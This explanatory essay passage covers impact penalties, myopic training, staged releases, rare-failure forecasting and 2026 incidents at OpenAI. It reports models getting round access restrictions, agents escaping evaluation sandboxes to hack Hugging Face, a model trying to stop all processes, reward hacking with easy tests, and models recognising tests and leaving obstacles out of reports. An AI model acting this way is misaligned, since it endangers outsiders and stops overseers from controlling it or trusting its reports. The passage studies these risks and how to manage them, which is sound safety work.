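The scheduler could also pay a penalty for how much it changes, whether or not the change is familiar. One such *impact penalty* is *attainable utility preservation*, which Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed. It measures an action's impact by how much the action changes the system's ability to pursue other goals, called auxiliary goals. The system's reward for taking action a in state s becomes

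R(s, a) − (w/N) × [|Q1(s, a) − Q1(s, ∅)| + … + |QN(s, a) − QN(s, ∅)|].

R is the ordinary proxy reward, and w sets the strength of the penalty. Each Q is the score the system could achieve on one of N auxiliary goals if it took the given action now and pursued that goal afterwards. ∅ means doing nothing. The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, so it also discourages the system from acquiring resources it doesn't need.

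For example, suppose the scheduler could score 10, 6 and 8 on three auxiliary goals after doing nothing, and 10, 2 and 9 after removing maintenance. The average change is (0 + 4 + 1)/3, or about 1.67. If removing maintenance raises the proxy reward by 3, the scheduler still benefits from doing so when w is 1, but not when w is 2.

The auxiliary goals don't have to describe anything people care about. Turner and colleagues found that even randomly generated goals made agents in small grid worlds more careful. Breaking an object often makes many goals harder to achieve, so a random selection of goals can reveal the damage. Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Tadepalli later ran a larger test in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, where an agent can easily disturb patterns unrelated to its task. With a single random auxiliary goal, the agent still did its task and avoided many side effects.

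These were simple simulated worlds with an obvious way of doing nothing. For a warehouse scheduler, doing nothing could mean that no parcels move, in which case any useful plan has a large impact, or that last month's calendar stays in force. Comparing with the warehouse's starting state instead would penalise the scheduler for changes that happen anyway, such as staff rearranging the shelves, and could reward it for preventing them.

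The choice of auxiliary goals also matters. A goal can only depend on what the system observes, so if the scheduler has no data on packers' breaks, no goal will refer to them directly. Shorter breaks might also leave its ability to pursue other goals almost unchanged, even though the packers would mind a great deal. The method has an advantage for maintenance because Q accounts for future rewards. A goal that needs working conveyors next year becomes harder to achieve as soon as maintenance hours are cut. But the scheduler has to learn this, and it could not do so from a simulator that leaves out wear.

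### Shorter horizons for language-model agents

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, discusses a related limit tried on language models. It restricts how far ahead training rewards a system for planning, rather than how hard the system optimises overall. Suppose a model writes tests and then writes code that has to pass them. Ordinary training can teach it to write easy tests, because these raise its later score. In *myopic* training, rewards from beyond a short horizon don't affect what the model learns, so the later score doesn't teach it to write easy tests. Farquhar and colleagues (2025) combined this with an overseer's approval of each step, and according to the DeepMind paper, the combination avoided multi-step reward hacking, including in this example.

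Myopic training is less suited to the warehouse, because using a maintenance slot for shipping gets more parcels out the same day. A short horizon would also remove one protection, since breakdowns months later could no longer lower the score. The overseer's approval could replace that protection, but only if the overseer noticed that maintenance was missing from the plan.

### What the system gives up

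*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* argues that making systems optimise less hard in general would probably reduce performance significantly, because the limit would restrict good plans as much as bad ones. It doesn't expect the method's benefits to justify its drawbacks.

The size of the loss depends on how often the base policy already produces good plans. If a company mainly wants the better plans that its own staff sometimes make, a quantiliser can deliver much of the improvement. In the normal-distribution example, choosing from the top tenth of the old plans gives just over half the gain of choosing from the top thousandth, and the limit on expected harm is a hundredth as high. But people also want advanced systems to do things that nobody knows how to do, such as developing a new cancer drug. The base policy almost never produces one, so a system held close to it almost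 never will either.

The benefit depends on harmful plans being harder to find than good ones, which the DeepMind paper describes as the intuition behind the approach. *Embedded Agency* gives this some support by arguing that different ways for a proxy to fail tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimisation. The intuition is plausible for an elaborate scheme such as rewriting a simulator, but much weaker for the scheduler, which can find the maintenance slots within a few attempts if it can edit the calendar at all. A limit loose enough to let it improve the calendar might also let it take those slots.

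These methods therefore suit tasks with a long record of safe practice, where moderate improvement is worthwhile and mistakes are serious. They are least attractive to a developer whose product sells because it goes beyond what people already do. Marklund and colleagues say that reducing the risk without reducing capability is an important open problem. They suggest letting people keep correcting the objective as they watch the system act, so the developer doesn't have to get it right before the system starts.

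## Can a staged release catch what the audit missed?

People can safely correct a system while it works only if they can tolerate its early mistakes. A *staged release* keeps those mistakes small by giving the system a little exposure at first and more only if nothing goes wrong. A company with 60 warehouses might proceed as follows.

1. Write down in advance which readings will stop the trial and who has to act on them. This is the *stopping rule*.
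2. Install the scheduler in one warehouse and keep the old planning method ready to take over.
3. Monitor the warehouse, including quantities that don't affect the scheduler's score.
4. If a reading crosses its limit, go back to the old method (a *rollback*) and find the cause.
5. If a fixed period passes and every reading stays within its limit, expand to six warehouses and repeat, then expand to all 60.

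The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists validated deployment, runtime assurance and interruptibility among its ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents.

A staged release produces a plan's real consequences, so nobody has to imagine them. Real conveyors wear out even if the simulator didn't include wear. A technician who arrives for a repair and finds the conveyor full of parcels will probably phone the manager, and the call adds maintenance to the list even if neither the company nor its auditors had thought of it. The stages also let the company choose a new proxy regularly, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend.

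### Which side effects appear in time

A staged release catches a side effect only if somebody can see it, its harm grows gradually with exposure, the company can undo it, and it appears before the next expansion. The scheduler's damage could easily appear too late.

Suppose a conveyor seizes after 20 weeks without maintenance. The company runs the scheduler in one warehouse for four weeks, in six for the next four, and then in all 60. When the first conveyor seizes in week 20, the last 54 warehouses have already gone 12 weeks without maintenance. Their conveyors will seize eight weeks later, because they started using the scheduler eight weeks after the first warehouse. If the technicians can service nearly all the warehouses before then, the company loses only a few conveyors. Otherwise it may lose dozens. If the company had waited 24 weeks before each expansion, only one warehouse would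 have been using the scheduler at the time. But a full release would have taken 48 weeks instead of eight.

A company that has never thought about maintenance has no reason to choose 24 weeks. But it could make one stage last as long as the slowest cycle it knows about, such as a year of seasonal demand, and might then discover the worn conveyors by accident.

Waiting doesn't help with harm that appears only at full scale. A single warehouse with a broken conveyor can borrow technicians from the other 59, so the trial might show only a short delay. If conveyors break at all 60 at once, no warehouse will have technicians to lend. A system that trades shares with a small budget can't crash the market, so a small trial can't show whether it would with a large budget.

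Rollback also may not undo what a model has already done. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that took part in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to report its results only on the company's Slack, but it got around the restrictions on outside access and published them publicly on GitHub. The company quickly withdrew the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record submissions cite it. Publishing a better training method hurt nobody, but withdrawing the submission would not have contained a dangerous one either.

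### How much a clean record proves

Suppose each use of a system fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failure in n uses is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the p that makes this chance 5%. For small p, that is

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 3,000 clean runs, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than 0.1%. But a rate of 0.1% would still produce 1,000 failures in a million uses. (The Good–Turing estimate after a clean record is simply zero, which is why the developer also needs an upper limit.)

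The rule also shows how risky each expansion is. If the next stage has twice as many uses as the clean trial, it could contain about six failures, and if it has ten times as many, about 30. To bring the expected number below one, the trial would have to be at least three times as large as the next stage. These figures assume independent runs, so 3,000 runs in one quiet month provide less evidence than 3,000 spread over a year.

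A staged release can limit how many failures occur before somebody intervenes, but it can't guarantee that the next stage will have none. If the developer stops the release at the first failure, the only further failures are those that happen before the stop takes effect. With a failure rate of 0.1% and 50,000 uses a day, a one-day delay allows about 50 more.

All of this applies only to failures that someone monitors. If the company records only parcels and accuracy, 3,000 weeks of excellent results set no upper limit on how often the scheduler removes maintenance.

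Human monitoring may also weaken the longer the system runs without an incident. Mitchell and colleagues review automation research, including a 1983 paper by Bainbridge, which found that operators lose skill and awareness as an automated system takes over more of the work. They also describe "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions stop paying close attention to them. If a company expands the release after every period without incidents, the system may be in widest use when its supervisors are least alert. Automatic alarms aren't subject to fatigue, but people still have to choose what triggers them.

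### Forecasting failures that have not happened

The rule of three uses only the fact that a test produced no failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from such a test by measuring how close each query came to producing a failure.

A query's *elicitation probability* is the chance that one answer to it shows a particular behaviour. If a model refuses a dangerous request 999 times out of 1,000, the elicitation probability of compliance is 0.1%, and a tester who asks once will probably see a refusal. The tester can estimate this probability by asking many times or, for a specific answer, by reading the probabilities the model assigns to each word.

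As the number of queries grows, the highest elicitation probability among them tends to rise. To predict how fast, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

Riskier queries have higher scores. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a simple pattern. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then near the top

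ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

where a is negative. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation. To forecast the riskiest of n queries, they extend the line to the score that only one query in n exceeds.

On such a line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p for the riskiest query by the same factor below 1. The invented example below uses about 0.71.

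| Number of queries | −ln p for the riskiest query | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1,000 | 7.07 | 0.085% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.67% |
| 100,000 | 3.54 | 2.9% |

A developer who tried 1,000 queries once each would probably see no failures. But extending the line to 100,000 queries would give a forecast that the worst of them produces a failure about once in 34 attempts.

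Jones and colleagues tested the method by making forecasts from small sets of queries and comparing them with results from much larger sets. In the misuse tests, the queries asked models how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were. This accuracy is useful but coarse, since with a forecast of 1% the true value could then be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%.

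An underestimate of the risk gives the developer false confidence. The method underestimated the true risk in 34% of cases, while a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, did so in 72%. Jones and colleagues also forecast how often different instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The average error was only 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, but Jones and colleagues warn that such answers might not reflect how a model behaves in open-ended situations.

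The method could help a developer decide when to expand a release. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability during deployment and forecasting how much longer the deployment can continue at low risk. But their experiments covered deployments at most a thousand times larger than the evaluation. A popular language model answers billions of queries a day, so a real forecast would often have to extrapolate much further.

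The forecasts also require the developer to define the behaviour in advance. Without a test for whether a given output shows the behaviour, the developer can't calculate an elicitation probability. The method therefore can't forecast changes in unlisted variables, such as the loss of maintenance.

A company could define failure more broadly, for example as any recorded quantity moving more than ten times its normal spread from its average. It could then forecast extremes in any variable the software recorded, including ones nobody suspected. Jones and colleagues did not test a definition this broad, and it would also count a harmless change of label printer as a failure.

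The mix of queries must also stay the same, which is unlikely in a staged release. The first users are often employees or volunteers, and later ones may bring different tasks or deliberately look for weaknesses. Jones and colleagues study only changes in the number of queries, and hope that past use will often resemble future use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) forecasts misaligned behaviour by simulating deployment with traffic from the company's internal use of its coding agent, but outside customers may ask for other things.

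### Systems that may be unsafe to test

For some systems, even the smallest stage of a release might be too large. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues make this argument about *long-term planning agents* in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024). They define such an agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to serve a given goal better over a long period.

If a highly capable agent tries to maximise its reward, and people might withhold that reward, the agent has a strong reason to stop them from interfering. To find out whether it would, a tester has to give it an opportunity. A real opportunity is dangerous because the agent might succeed, while a fake one is uninformative if the agent recognises it, because the agent then has a reason to behave well until the developer deploys it.

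A staged release doesn't avoid this problem, because its first stage is a test in which the agent has real opportunities to cause harm. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) adds that an agent could behave harmlessly until a date by which it expects developers to have deployed it, or misbehave only when its supervisors aren't watching. Harmless behaviour during a small release would then be almost no evidence that the agent will stay harmless when it has many more users.

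Cohen and colleagues conclude that governments should prohibit developers from building long-term planning agents above a certain level of capability, and should strictly control the resources needed to build them. In the interview, Cohen says regulators could use a list of dangerous capabilities and estimate how much computing power an agent would need to acquire them. He would exempt systems that only imitate people, and would relax the rules once researchers can reliably tell which agents are safe.

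Testers might try to fool the agent with a convincing simulation. Cohen thinks this might work for a while, but that success with agents that don't recognise the simulation would be no evidence about agents that do. Hundreds of papers could show that the technique works on the best current agents and still be irrelevant to the next ones. This is a serious objection to relying on simulations alone. But testers might have some warning before the technique fails, because an agent that recognises only some tests could still reveal itself in others.

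Another objection is that the ban would also stop harmless and useful agents. Cohen accepts that it would produce false positives and that computing power is a crude measure. He argues that regulators can't wait for a precise boundary, because by then somebody might have built a dangerous agent. Whether the ban is worth the false positives depends mainly on how likely such an agent is to try to escape control, which nobody can yet measure directly. According to Cohen, academics who disagree mostly call the argument speculative or say they worry more about something else, and neither reply identifies a flawed premise, though this is his own account of his critics.

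Other proposals are less drastic. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* accepts much of the testing problem but proposes regulating agents by how autonomously they operate. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a later paper that reflects Bengio's views, proposes building AI for science that isn't an agent at all. In an online discussion of that paper, one reader argued that the distinction between agents and non-agents doesn't hold for highly capable systems. Another thought that a system is more likely to become a dangerous agent if its training rewards outcomes over long periods, which supports the focus on long-term planning.

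The original argument doesn't apply to the warehouse scheduler, which can't leave the warehouse and has no reason to behave differently in a trial. But testing for ordinary side effects involves a milder version of the same choice. A simulator that doesn't model wear can't show whether the scheduler wears out the conveyors, while a trial on real conveyors damages them. The company can accept the real trial because the most it should lose is one warehouse's conveyors. If an agent could take control of other systems, a small first stage might not limit the harm.

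### The incidents and pauses of 2026

The clearest recent case of a limited release revealing problems that an audit had missed comes from OpenAI. According to its July post, the company built a model to work on its own for very long periods and released it to a limited number of internal users under monitoring. These users saw unwanted behaviour that the evaluations before deployment had not covered. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations, and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks.

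OpenAI also built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, because individually acceptable steps can add up to something the user would never have approved. The monitor can pause a session and ask the user to look at it. To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and the company judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access.

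One action the safeguards missed looks like a genuine side effect. When some file searches stalled, the model tried to stop every process on the machine that it had permission to stop. The command timed out, so nothing happened, but it could otherwise have ended unrelated work.

This account supports staged release, though it comes from the company that built the model and gives no failure rates. OpenAI also reported that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access several weeks earlier. But that report covered only the internal deployment, and evaluations elsewhere in the company went badly wrong in the same month.

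OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that models in internal cybersecurity evaluations, running with reduced safeguards, got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they also hacked four other services. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that the research institute METR investigated and found that about 700 agents had taken part over six days. Red Sky Alliance says that agents from Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI have also been involved in incidents during cybersecurity evaluations.

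These agents did their damage during tests, before any release to customers. A developer who plans stages only by the number of customers would therefore miss earlier exposure, which includes training and any evaluation in which an agent can run commands.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided not to stop the evaluation. If a written rule had covered this kind of alert, they might not have had that choice. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and its most advanced training runs, and had not covered every task in which a model used tools.

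The July incident was mostly a failure of containment, rather than an extreme value in an unlisted variable. OpenAI knew that its agents should stay off the internet and out of other companies' systems, and had built controls to enforce this. It also claims in its technical report that the safeguards on its released products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. If so, OpenAI could already detect the problem but hadn't applied those safeguards to these evaluations.

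The incident is better evidence of a capability gap, because the agents found routes that the designers of the controls had not closed. OpenAI concluded that it was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026). The failures in internal use are closer to the unlisted case, since the company's evaluations had not covered them, but several of those also broke explicit restrictions.

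The evidence for Cohen and colleagues' argument is mixed. The evaluations endangered outsiders, though on a far smaller scale than the loss of control the article describes. They were also informative, because the agents misbehaved openly enough for investigators to reconstruct what had happened.

OpenAI then applied a form of staging to training. For two weeks, it paused training of its latest models intended for deployment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes the company as saying that its largest planned run would wait while smaller runs tested the models' behaviour and the safeguards. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that in September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and that the company again paused training of its most capable models.

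OpenAI announced on 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, that it had moved this work into offline environments, used its strongest models to search for ways out, and resumed training. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*, a Russian-language article, dates the restart to 1 October. It also describes a central system for stopping models. The software that runs a model has to request permission from this system before the model produces any output, and the system refuses if somebody has stopped the task. A stop takes effect within 35 seconds. A separate monitoring model can also order a stop. If the central system fails, it blocks all requests until it is working again.

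This is a much stronger stopping mechanism than having a staff member decide whether an alert looks serious. But a person or a monitor still has to detect the problem, and stopping a model doesn't undo what it has already done.

OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model wasn't good enough at staying within what users had authorised, and launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The new model's system card, quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that it shows more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it is being evaluated, and is more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its own work. Both results make clean tests less convincing and give some support to the worry about uninformative tests. Zvi goes further and predicts that without a change of course, future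 versions will always recognise tests, but this comparison can't establish that.

In November, four outside organisations also agreed to examine OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, while Apollo Research will test whether models could secretly work against their developers. Goodfire will analyse models during training. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, and this work is the most likely to reveal an unlisted variable. The agreement came as California sued OpenAI over what the state says were 80 loss-of-control incidents.
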